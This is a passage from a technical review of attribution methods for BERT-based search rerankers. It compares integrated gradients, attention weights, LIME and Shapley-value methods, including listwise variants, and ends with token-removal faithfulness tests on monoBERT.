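Here *F* is the output to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one. A token's score is the sum over its 1,024 numbers.

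At each point of the path, the sum over *i* of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) times the gradient is the rate at which *F* changes with α. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the attributions must add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. If the path takes the logit steadily from 0 to 6, the integrated gradients of the probability sum to 0.9975 − 0.5 ≈ 0.50, whereas multiplying the slope at the end of the path by the distance gives only 0.015. The two phrases about seven minutes now each get half the credit, because the gradient 1 − α averages one half along the path. Integrated gradients also have a sign, unlike IBA scores, so they can correctly give "ostrich" a negative score.

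Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate errors in the method from errors in the model or the effects of unnatural test inputs. They cite a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other axioms, and they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs the same score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms lead to the same method but adds that this "does not make the operator assumption-free", because each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

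One of these axioms, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that return the same output for every input. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, and the two sorting programs show why it is hard to accept in full. Integrated gradients describe the function a reranker computes, but by design they can't show which of several possible procedures the reranker uses to compute it.

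### The scale and the number of steps

Choosing between probability and logit can change the order of the tokens with integrated gradients, but not with plain gradients. Suppose that "water" raises the logit from −3 to 3 over the first half of the path, and "neutral" raises it from 3 to 9 over the second half. This can happen even though both words' vectors grow together, because the network may respond to them at different points. Integrating the logit gives each word 6. Integrating the probability gives "water" 0.905 and "neutral" 0.047, because the probability was already near 1 when "neutral" took effect.

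The logit seems the better choice for questions about rank. Integrated gradients are linear, so the map for the logit margin between two passages is one passage's map minus the other's, and a query word that raises both logits equally gets zero. Vast and colleagues (2026) use a related target, a sigmoid of the logit margin between a relevant and a non-relevant passage, but they score neurons and attention heads instead of tokens.

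A computer can only approximate the integral, by averaging gradients at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 gradient calls as the usual range. Suppose the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 between 40% and 42% of the way along the path. Twenty evenly spaced points, at 2.5%, 7.5% and so on, all miss the rise, while 300 would put about six points inside it. Checking completeness would reveal the error, because the attributions from 20 points would sum to far less than the expected 0.90. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, used 100 steps on monoBERT and verified that this was enough. Their 2026 study places most of the steps where the output changes.

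### The search for a neutral text

The neutral input is harder to choose. It should represent the absence of whatever the map is meant to explain. A black image is a common choice for photographs, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for each token, but no word has that vector and it never appeared in the model's training. The other common choice is [PAD], a filler token used to make sequences equal in length. The model normally masks [PAD] out of its attention, so a sequence of visible [PAD] tokens is also unlike its training inputs. Most points on the path blend a real word with a filler and don't correspond to any text.

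The score a neutral input should get is also unsettled. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the model's output. Vast and colleagues define a neutral input as one for which "relevant" and "not relevant" are equally probable. Its relevance probability is 0.5 but its logit is zero, so the two recommendations agree if one explains the logit.

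In the 2024 study, Vast and colleagues tested four candidates for a neutral input, using 1,000 MS MARCO inputs to the BERT-large version of monoBERT. They averaged the probability of "relevant" minus the probability of "not relevant", which would be zero for a neutral input.

| Input | Mean difference | Implied mean probability of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 | 1.00 |
| Query replaced by [PAD] | 1 | 1.00 |
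| Query replaced by zero vectors | 1 | 1.00 |
| Everything replaced by zero vectors | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Everything replaced by [PAD] | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Even without a query, monoBERT still gave the passage a relevance probability close to 1. This may reflect its behaviour on unfamiliar input more than its use of queries. But if only the query is padded, completeness requires the query tokens' attributions to add up to the change in probability, which is close to zero, so the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Vast and colleagues padded everything, which still leaves a probability of about 0.6. They did not test padding the passage alone.

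The choice of which tokens to pad also determines which tokens can get credit. A token that is the same in the neutral and real inputs has *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub> = 0 and gets zero credit. Suppose the score is the presence of "water" in the query multiplied by its presence in the passage. Padding only the query gives the query's "water" the full credit of 1, and padding only the passage does the same for the passage's "water". Padding both gives each one half. Separate maps for the query and passage therefore count the match twice, and comparing their totals makes no sense.

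The choice of baseline affects the results in practice. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment by Fernando and colleagues with DeepSHAP, a related method that also compares the input with a neutral document. The explanations for top-ranked news articles changed depending on the neutral document used. With some choices, the most important words largely agreed with those from LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and with others they did not. In the 2024 study of neurons, replacing [PAD] with zero vectors weakened the largest effects but did not change the conclusions.

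*Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) illustrates how the neutral input can determine what an attribution map means. The cross-encoder reads the passage's BM25 score as text between the query and the passage. Integrated gradients over 100 queries, each with 1,000 passages, gave the score high attributions. With [PAD] as the neutral input, such an attribution measures the effect of having any score there, whereas using the candidates' average BM25 score would measure the effect of the passage's particular score, which is closer to what one wants to know. The rankings suggest the score matters. For "what is the shingles jab", the ordinary cross-encoder ranked a passage about roof shingles first, while the version with BM25 scores ranked it 69th.

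### What an attention weight measures

Each layer of BERT runs several attention computations side by side, called heads. For every position *i*, a head computes three vectors, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v** (this "query" has nothing to do with the search query). Its output at that position is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

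where *d* is the length of the vectors and the softmax makes the weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> positive and sum to 1 over *j*. BERT-large has 384 heads, so a pair of 70 tokens produces about 1.9 million weights. An attention map averages these in some way to get one number per token.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that what one position passes to another depends on the size of the transformed vector as well as the attention weight. For example, [SEP] with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 would add 0.06, while "water" with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 would add 0.2. When the study included vector lengths, it found that special tokens contribute little to attention outputs in BERT. Weights also have no sign. They describe only one layer, so they don't show whether later layers use its output.

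Special tokens score highest when tokens are scored by attention weight alone. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) ran BERT-base, before any training on relevance, over 1,000 Wikipedia segments. Heads put much of their weight, often more than half, on [CLS] in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the deep layers. Since a head's weights must sum to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head, and putting it on a token with little content does the least harm.

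In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, as summarised by Anand and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues (2019) analysed a BERT reranker's attention on MS MARCO. [CLS] and [SEP] received the most attention, and removing them made ranking much worse. Stopwords such as "the" received about as much attention as other words, but removing them did not seem to affect the ranking, so attention was a poor guide to importance, at least for stopwords.

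### Attention against gradients on monoBERT

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, computed both kinds of score for the same reranker. Their published code downloads the 12-layer BERT-base, although Vast and colleagues describe the reranker as the large version. Zhan and colleagues grouped the input into [CLS] and [SEP], query tokens, passage tokens and periods, and tracked each group across layers. They replaced the query or the passage with [PAD], one at a time, to create the neutral input for integrated gradients.

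Zhan and colleagues found that special tokens and periods received a large share of BERT's attention, but that attention weights correlated negatively with integrated gradients. They conclude that BERT "dumps redundant attention weights" on tokens that occur in very many documents and carry little information about relevance, which they think may threaten the model's robustness. They also found no significant difference in the distribution of attention between relevant and irrelevant pairs. Attention totals can hardly explain a relevance score if they look the same for both kinds of pairs, although single heads may still differ.

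A negative correlation shows that at least one of the two measures is misleading, but not which one. Part of the low attribution of special tokens may also come from the set-up. If [CLS] and [SEP] stay in place while the query is padded, their input vectors are the same in both versions, so integrated gradients must give them zero at the input. In deeper layers their vectors differ because they contain information from the query, so low attributions there are real evidence. Another problem for the query maps is that padding the query may barely change the probability. Vast and colleagues measured this on BERT-large, and it may not hold for BERT-base.

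[SEP] can affect the score without carrying any information about relevance. Removing it may disrupt the ranking simply because its attention weight shifts to other tokens. Vast and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. Their gradient scores for monoBERT marked transfers of information towards [SEP] as important, but not the later processing at [SEP]. They take this as a sign that [SEP] serves to absorb attention, though they add that their gradient method may not always identify the parts that matter for relevance. Jiang and colleagues used IBA and found that [CLS] gathers evidence mainly after layer 16, which they contrast with the impression that attention analyses give.

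### The dispute over attention as explanation

The wider dispute began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks with a single attention layer on classification, question answering and entailment. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and mostly found weak correlations. They then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched, for each input, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, which makes it hard to call either set the explanation for the prediction.

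Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them freely for each input, whereas a real network computes them with parameters shared across all inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words, with success that varied by dataset. They also fed the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped that network more than the weights from the imitating models. On some of the datasets, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so results on those datasets can't show whether attention explains predictions.

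The two sets of results are compatible, because learned attention can carry useful information about which words matter even if other attention patterns would give the same output. But usefulness to a second network is a weaker property than faithfulness. These recurrent networks are also an easy case, since one weighted sum leads almost directly to the prediction, whereas monoBERT mixes the tokens through 24 layers of attention before it makes a prediction. Anand and colleagues describe the debate as ongoing, and Vast and colleagues say that researchers now combine attention patterns with other methods.

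*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) combines gradients and attention weights by applying integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights, scaling them up from zero to their actual values. This gives each weight a signed score for its contribution to the output. But the all-zero starting point can never occur in the model's normal operation, because attention weights must sum to 1.

### Propagation rules

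Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network, dividing it at each step among the values that produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that its results can differ between two networks that compute the same function. That sensitivity may be an advantage for someone who wants to know how a reranker arrives at its score, if the rules for dividing the score follow what the network does.

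Such rules are difficult to write for attention because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP (2024) supplies rules for these steps. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021) developed another method for transformers and tested it on text by checking whether it found the excerpts that people had marked as leading to a decision. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this test measures plausibility. Neither Anand and colleagues' survey nor the methods review in Vast and colleagues' 2026 study lists an application of AttnLRP or similar transformer rules to a cross-encoder. Jiang and colleagues used integrated gradients as the gradient method in their removal test, where it came second to IBA.

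## Surrogate models and Shapley values, for one passage and for a whole ranking

Surrogate models and Shapley values need only the reranker's scores, whereas gradients, attention weights and IBA require access to its internals. Surrogate models and Shapley values therefore also work on a commercial reranker that returns only scores. Both approaches delete words from the text, rescore it many times, and work out from the results how much each word contributed. They can explain any quantity computed from the output, and researchers have used them to explain the order of a whole list as well as the score of one passage.

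### LIME on one query and passage

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) dates from 2016, and its inventors designed it for classifiers. Applied to a query and a passage, it has four steps:

1. Make a few thousand copies of the passage and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Score every copy against the original query.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is lower the more the copy differs from the full passage.
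4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the words still present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The linear model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the reranker near this one passage. In the notation of Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Rank-LIME*, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-\Delta(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

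Here *z* is one shortened copy, *f*(*z*) is the reranker's score for it, and Δ(*z*) is its distance from the full text. The width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω(*g*) penalises surrogates that use many words. A linear model cannot represent an effect that two words have only together, so the quality of the explanation depends on how close to linear the reranker is near the full text. Most of the copies also contain broken sentences, which were rare in the reranker's training data.

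### EXS and LIRME

Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, built a search system that uses LIME to answer three questions: why a document is relevant, why it outranks another, and how the ranker understood the query. LIME expects a probability, but a ranker's score can be any number. Singh and Anand therefore offer three ways to convert the score of a shortened document:

- *Top-k:* the probability is 1 if the shortened document still outscores the document at rank *k*, and 0 otherwise.
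- *Score:* the probability is its score divided by that of the top document, with a maximum of 1.
- *Rank:* the probability is 1 − *r*/*k*, where *r* is its new rank, or 0 if it falls out of the top *k*.

When scores are close, the choice of probability can greatly change how important a word appears. In the yoga ranking, the top five passages score 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. If deleting one word lowers the first passage's score to 9.30, the passage drops to fourth. With *k* = 5, the top-k probability stays at 1, the score-based probability falls from 1 to 0.993, and the rank-based probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

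To explain why document A outranks document B, EXS uses the top-k conversion with B's score as the threshold. It deletes words only from A, so a word in B that lowered B's score can't appear in the explanation. To explain the query's intent, EXS sums each word's coefficients over all the top documents. It never changes the query, so query words get no attribution of their own.

The only evidence in the EXS paper is an example explaining DRMM, a neural ranker from 2016, on the query "Rail Strikes", using 2,000 shortened copies. Words such as "union" and "transport" count towards relevance, and "also" and "for" count against it. From the chart for one news article, Singh and Anand conclude that removing "jimmy" could raise its relevance and removing "strike" could lower it a lot. They don't report the two extra runs of the ranker that would have tested this.

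Verma and Ganguly (2019), in *LIRME*, skip the conversion and fit the surrogate directly to the scores. According to Anand and colleagues, they also compared ways of choosing the words to delete. They scored each explanation by how closely it matched a list of important terms drawn from documents that assessors had judged relevant. Choosing uniformly, or favouring words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, gave closer matches than choosing by position. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) calls this reference list overly simplistic. The list also reflects what a ranker should use, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against measuring faithfulness that way. The ranker was a word-counting formula, so Verma and Ganguly could have compared the surrogate with the formula's exact contributions.

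These methods have done poorly in later tests. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* found EXS and LIRME less faithful than its own variant of LIME on rankers with known feature importances. In Jiang and colleagues' removal test on monoBERT, LIME did worse than deleting tokens at random.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among its members. For a reranker, the tokens are the team and the score is the reward. Imagine starting with no tokens and adding them one at a time. Each token changes the score by some amount, which depends on the tokens already present. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of adding the tokens. For *m* tokens, with *v*(*S*) the score when only the tokens in *S* are present, it is

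$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *M* is the set of all tokens. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before token *i*.

Take a text with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and these invented scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| *a* only | 0.30 |
| *b* only | 0.25 |
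| Both | 0.90 |

If *a* comes first, it adds 0.25 and *b* then adds 0.60. If *b* comes first, it adds 0.20 and *a* then adds 0.65. The averages are

φ<sub>a</sub> = (0.25 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.45

φ<sub>b</sub> = (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40

The two Shapley values add up to 0.85, exactly the difference between the full text and the empty one. Deleting one token at a time from the full text gives 0.65 for *a* and 0.60 for *b*, a total of 1.25. This total is too high because single deletion credits each token with the full 0.40 that appears only when both are present, while the Shapley value gives each token half of it. For the two interchangeable phrases about seven minutes, single deletion gives too little credit, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally, as integrated gradients do.

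Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

- *Efficiency:* this is the completeness of integrated gradients, with the empty text as the neutral input.
- *Missingness:* a token that never changes the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry:* two tokens that always have the same effect get the same attribution.
- *Monotonicity:* if a token adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other tokens are present, its attribution in the first model is at least as high.

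These properties determine how to divide the credit, given the scores of all the shortened texts, but they don't show that the scores of texts such as "seven the for" are related to how the reranker processes the full passage.

A passage of 56 words has about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> subsets, so nobody can score them all. The usual approximation, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights a subset *S* by

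$$\pi(S)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. In the two-token example, the coefficients must therefore add up to 0.85, and fitting the other two scores as closely as possible again gives 0.45 and 0.40. With LIME's weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each text with one token missing and 0.1 for the empty text, the same regression gives 0.57 and 0.52. LIME gets closer to single deletion as the neighbourhood narrows, so LIME and Shapley values disagree partly because they are defined differently.

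### DeepSHAP and the choice of reference document

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values without sampling. It runs the network on the document and on a reference document, then traces the difference in output back through the layers to the input words. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tested it on three pre-BERT rankers: DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM. They used 50 difficult queries from Robust04, a collection of news articles, and explained the top three documents for each. They kept the query the same in the reference input and changed only the document.

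In a comparison of five kinds of reference document, the words selected with any two of them overlapped by less than 50% in most cases. For the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes at a Nigerian university, all five ten-word lists included "cult". Three also included "style", while the list produced with a reference document from near the bottom of the search results included "college", "university" and "buccaneers".

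Low overlap doesn't prove that DeepSHAP computed anything incorrectly. A reference document from the bottom of the top 1,000 is often about a related subject, so the explanation covers what sets the article apart from weaker candidates. With a reference made of stopwords, the explanation covers what sets the article apart from text with no particular subject. But a user who sees one list of words can't tell which comparison produced it, and the results give no reason to prefer one comparison over another.

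Fernando and colleagues used LIME as a substitute for ground truth to choose among the references. The table gives the share of LIME's top ten words that appear among DeepSHAP's top 50.

| Reference document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-vocabulary tokens | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
| Words common in the collection | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Words with a low query-likelihood score | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
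| Random document outside the top 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Random document from the bottom of the top 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

No reference is best for all three rankers. The measure is also lenient, since it looks for ten words among DeepSHAP's 50 and does not account for whether the two methods agree on the sign. Fernando and colleagues justify relying on LIME by noting that its linear model was 90% to 99% accurate on shortened documents. But a model that always predicts the same label would also be accurate if most shortened documents keep that label, and they do not report how often the label changed. DeepSHAP and LIME agreed least for PACRR-DRMM, the ranker for which the linear model was most accurate.

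### What replaces the score when the output is an order

LIME and the Shapley value both need a number for every shortened input, so neither can be applied directly to a ranking. The three listwise methods handle this differently. RankingSHAP uses Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orders. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

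**Rank-LIME** fits LIME's surrogate to a whole ranking. The surrogate has one weight per word, shared by all the passages. For each altered version of the list, it scores every passage by adding up the weights of its words, then sorts the passages by score. LIME's squared error can't compare two orderings, and Kendall's tau isn't differentiable, so Chowdhury and colleagues fit the weights with smooth losses used to train rankers. They also alter word frequencies according to how the words co-occur in 1,000 training documents, to avoid very unnatural texts.

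**RankingSHAP** computes Shapley values with Kendall's tau as the reward. It removes some features from every document, reranks the list, and measures the agreement with the original order. If removing "minutes" swaps the first two of three passages, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, compared with 1 for the full text. Other measures can replace tau, such as how far a particular document moves or how much the top *k* changes.

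**RankSHAP** uses nDCG as the reward, which requires a relevance grade for each passage. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using the reranker's own scores when human grades are missing. The attributions then show which words keep the passages in their original order, because that order has a perfect nDCG by definition. With human grades, the attributions show which words improve the ranking, and a word that misleads the reranker gets a negative value.

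All of these methods can remove a word from the whole list at once. In the RankSHAP experiments, a word absent from a subset disappears from the query and every passage. This handles shared words properly, such as "egg" in the query of list A, which changes the scores but not the order. But it also merges all occurrences of the word, so the result can't show whether "egg" mattered in the query, the third passage or both. RankingSHAP similarly replaces a numeric feature with one background value in every document.

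### Which Shapley properties carry over

*RankingSHAP* claims that its method has all the standard properties of Shapley values because it only changes the function they are applied to. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury and colleagues reject this argument. They conclude that RankingSHAP satisfies none of the four properties and that their own method satisfies all four because nDCG is a sum over documents.

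RankingSHAP's use of Kendall's tau to compute Shapley values seems to be valid. The Shapley theorem holds for any function that assigns a number to each subset of features, whether or not that number is a sum over documents. Kendall's tau between the original order and the order under a given subset is such a function. The criticism applies to a different formula, which compares the reranker's order with a surrogate's order inside the regression, whereas RankingSHAP passes one tau value per subset to ordinary KernelSHAP. Tau compares pairs of documents, so adding an irrelevant feature does not change the number of pairs, contrary to one of the counterexamples. RankingSHAP's attributions do not add up to a change in nDCG, but the method was not designed to make them do so.

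Both methods have a less obvious problem with efficiency. Removing every word from the query and all the passages leaves identical empty inputs, which all get the same score, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. If it keeps tied passages in their original order, the empty list counts as perfectly ranked, and the attributions must add up to zero. If it shuffles them, tau averages zero and the attributions add up to about 1. Rank-LIME doesn't guarantee any of the four properties, because its weights and losses are not those of the Shapley value.

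### Experiments on text rerankers

The Rank-LIME and RankSHAP studies both test their methods on cross-encoders and measure fidelity the same way. They keep only the most important words (eight for Rank-LIME, seven for RankSHAP), score each passage by adding up the attributions of the words it contains, and compute Kendall's tau between the resulting order and the reranker's.

Rank-LIME (Chowdhury et al.) explained the top ten passages for 50 MS MARCO queries, ranked by BM25 and by rerankers built on BERT and T5, a text-to-text language model. RankSHAP (Chowdhury et al.) used 250 queries from MS MARCO and 250 from Robust04, added a reranker built on Llama 2, and explained lists of 10, 20 and 100. The table gives the results for BERT on MS MARCO.

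| Method | Rank-LIME study, top 10 | RankSHAP study, top 10 | RankSHAP study, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| EXS, combined over passages | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| EXS, combined over pairs | 0.42 | – | – |
| Rank-LIME | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | – | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | – | 0.59 | 0.39 |

RankSHAP's tau of 0.59 means that it puts about 36 of the 45 pairs in a top ten in the right order, against 33 for RankingSHAP. Its results were similar on the other neural rerankers, at 0.56 on T5 and 0.60 on Llama 2. It did only slightly better on BM25, at 0.63, even though BM25 is a sum over words and the measure should suit it. With 100 passages, fidelity drops for every method, because seven words can hardly separate that many passages when many contain the same few of those words or none.

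RankSHAP's lead over Rank-LIME is probably smaller than the table suggests. The RankSHAP study ran Rank-LIME with the NeuralNDCG loss and changed one word at a time. That setting also scored 0.41 in the Rank-LIME study, but the best setting in the Rank-LIME study, which changes groups of words, scored 0.49.

Some of the RankSHAP figures are also hard to trust. Its six results for BERT on Robust04 match its six results for BERT on MS MARCO to two decimals, and the same is true of T5. Such matches are very unlikely because Robust04 contains news articles and MS MARCO contains web passages, especially as the competing methods' results differ between the two datasets. The study also reports a fidelity of 0.49 when it replaces nDCG with cumulative gain, the plain sum of the relevance grades. With fixed grades, that sum is the same for every order of the ten passages, so every attribution should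 be zero. The implementation must differ from the definition, but the study does not explain how.

The fidelity measure has a deeper flaw, because an attribution for an order doesn't show which passages a word helps. Suppose passage P scores 0.97, and the passage about the ostrich egg scores 0.40 but would score 0.98 without "ostrich". Taking the reranker's scores as grades, removing "ostrich" swaps the two passages and lowers nDCG from 1 to

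(0.40 + 0.97/1.585) / (0.97 + 0.40/1.585) ≈ 0.83

So "ostrich" helps preserve the order and gets a positive attribution. The fidelity measure then adds this positive number to the score of the ostrich passage, even though the word lowers that score. RankingSHAP's attributions have the same ambiguity. The reconstruction still does better than random weights, perhaps because most of the selected words raise the scores of the passages that contain them.

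High fidelity would not show that the reranker relies on the selected words either. Neither study reports how well BM25's order agrees with the BERT reranker's. If word matching alone reaches a tau of 0.4 or 0.5, a list of query words would score well on this measure whether or not the reranker relies on them.

Chowdhury and colleagues also asked 30 people to reorder sets of five passages using a bar chart of attributions, and to guess the query. With RankSHAP charts, their orders agreed with BERT's at a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random charts. Their guesses scored 0.69 for similarity to the real query, compared with 0.58 for RankingSHAP. These are gains of about 8% and 19% over RankingSHAP, although the paper's text gives 19.1% and at least 30.9%. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that a word with a positive attribution had moved the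 passages containing it up, which is wrong for words like "ostrich". The result for random charts suggests that participants also drew on their own judgement of the passages.

### Experiments on tables of numbers

*RankingSHAP* tested a ranker made of decision trees, rather than a text reranker, on MQ2008 and MSLR-10k, where each query–document pair is a row of 46 or 136 precomputed numbers. Because exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, the study estimated them from 65,536 samples and used the estimates as ground truth. It then measured how many places, on average, each method ranked the three most important features away from their ground-truth positions.

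| Method | MQ2008 | MSLR-10k |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.1 | 66.9 |
| LIME on scores, averaged over the top 5 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| SHAP on scores, averaged over the top 5 | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged over documents | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |

RankingSHAP matches the ground truth best by a wide margin, but that ground truth is the quantity RankingSHAP approximates, computed with more samples, so the result shows that it converges well. The other methods estimate different quantities, and their errors mostly reflect how far those quantities are from a Shapley value of tau. A second measure, the distance between attribution values, is even less informative. On MSLR-10k, SHAP on scores has an error of 3.17 for the top three features, while random attributions have an error of 0.012, because SHAP's values are in units of the ranker's score and the reference values are in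 units of tau.

### Can explanations of single scores explain an order?

All three listwise methods are based on the claim that explaining one score at a time is not enough to explain a ranking. *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018) made an early version of this claim, saying that methods for explaining single predictions are hard to apply to a ranking because it combines many decisions. In the Rank-LIME paper, Chowdhury and colleagues say that in early experiments, the features that explained single passages could not reliably reproduce the order, but they give no figures.

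The best illustration is a simulated hiring system in *RankingSHAP*. The model adds up each candidate's skills, experience and normalised grades, and multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job requirements. In one scenario, all three candidates meet them:

| Candidate | Score | Score if nobody met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.37 | 0.237 |
| Second | 2.18 | 0.218 |
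| Third | 1.67 | 0.167 |

Meeting the requirements accounts for most of each score but doesn't affect the order, so SHAP on scores gives this feature a high value, while RankingSHAP gives it a value near zero. Across five such scenarios, RankingSHAP's attributions matched those expected from the model's design, while the averaged SHAP values did not in three.

This shows only that an *average* of single-score explanations can mislead. A cross-encoder scores each passage separately, so the scores alone determine the order. Suppose we compute exact Shapley values for each passage, using an empty query and an empty passage as the baseline. Every passage then has the same baseline score, and by the efficiency property its attributions sum to the difference between its score and that baseline. Sorting the passages by these sums therefore reproduces the reranker's order exactly. The information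 about the order is lost only when someone merges the attributions for separate passages into one list of words.

Comparing two passages' separate maps is also useful because, as with integrated gradients, the difference between them is the map for the passages' margin, provided that both use the same deletions. But in the hiring example, the margin between the first two candidates shrinks from 0.183 to 0.018 when nobody meets the requirements. An explanation of the margin would therefore attribute part of the gap to that feature, even though it can't change who comes first. Taking logarithms of the scores removes this effect, because multiplying every score by 0.1 lowers every logarithm by the same amount.

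A listwise method can show which words keep the passages in their particular order, which averaged maps can't. For text rerankers, the measured benefit is still uncertain. In the Rank-LIME study, fidelity on BERT was 0.47 for Rank-LIME and 0.42 for EXS explanations combined over pairs of passages, with only 50 queries and no error bars.

### The cost in reranker calls

EXS needs 2,000 calls to the reranker to explain one document. The RankSHAP study allows every method 5,000 samples per ranking, and each sample means rescoring every passage in the list, so explaining a top ten takes 50,000 calls and a top 100 takes 500,000. Reranking 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 calls, so explaining one top ten takes as many calls as reranking for 50 queries. Integrated gradients with 100 steps would need 1,000 calls for the same ten passages, although each call also includes a backward pass.

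For a reranker that scores passages separately, a listwise explanation can require no more computation than ten single-passage explanations. If all ten passages share the same deletions, one table of 50,000 scores is enough to compute the Shapley values of each score, of any margin, and of Kendall's tau. An engineer could then see which words preserve the ranking and which passages' scores they raise, which would resolve the ambiguity about "ostrich".

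Even 5,000 samples may be too few. Ten passages can contain a few hundred different words, and 100 passages well over a thousand, so a linear model fitted to a top-100 ranking may have fewer than five samples for each coefficient. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that RankSHAP's results may depend on how densely it samples. In the Rank-LIME study, changing groups of words instead of single words raised fidelity from 0.43 to 0.49 with the best loss function, but it also increased the time to generate an explanation from 340 to 500 seconds.

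## Tests that remove the highlighted tokens

If an attribution map is faithful, deleting the tokens with the highest attributions should lower the passage's score more than deleting other tokens. Anyone who can run the reranker can check this prediction. Singh and Anand made such a prediction about the word "strike" but did not check it. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on monoBERT for thousands of queries, and the results are their main evidence that IBA maps are faithful.

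### The removal test on monoBERT

The test covers all 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set and the BERT-large version of monoBERT. It compares four orderings of the tokens: by IBA, by integrated gradients, by LIME and at random. Each ordering goes through the same steps:

1. Rank all tokens except [CLS] and [SEP], which stay in the text throughout.
2. Delete the top 11% and score the shortened text with the original reranker.
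3. Delete more tokens and score again, until none are left.
4. At each step, average the probability of the given label over all queries.

Jiang and colleagues then rescale the average probability *p̄*:

$$d=\frac{\bar p-m}{o-m}$$

Here *o* is the average probability for the full text, and *m* is the lowest probability any method reaches once every token is removed. They call *d* the normalised probability drop, but it is 1 for the full text and 0 at the end, so it is the share of the probability that remains.

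The methods already differ widely after the first deletion:

| Ordering | Drop in probability |
|---|---|
| IBA | 0.565 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.265 |
| Random | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.043 |

Jiang and colleagues also give normalised drops of 61.3% for IBA and 29.0% for integrated gradients. Dividing the raw drops by these percentages gives an *o* − *m* of about 0.92, so the full texts must score at least 0.92 on average and the empty ones at most 0.08. The test therefore seems to use passages marked relevant, most of which monoBERT scored close to 1.

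Random deletion also leaves broken text, but it causes a drop of only 0.135. Damage to the grammar is therefore unlikely to explain most of IBA's 0.565 drop, so the maps must contain information about what monoBERT depends on.

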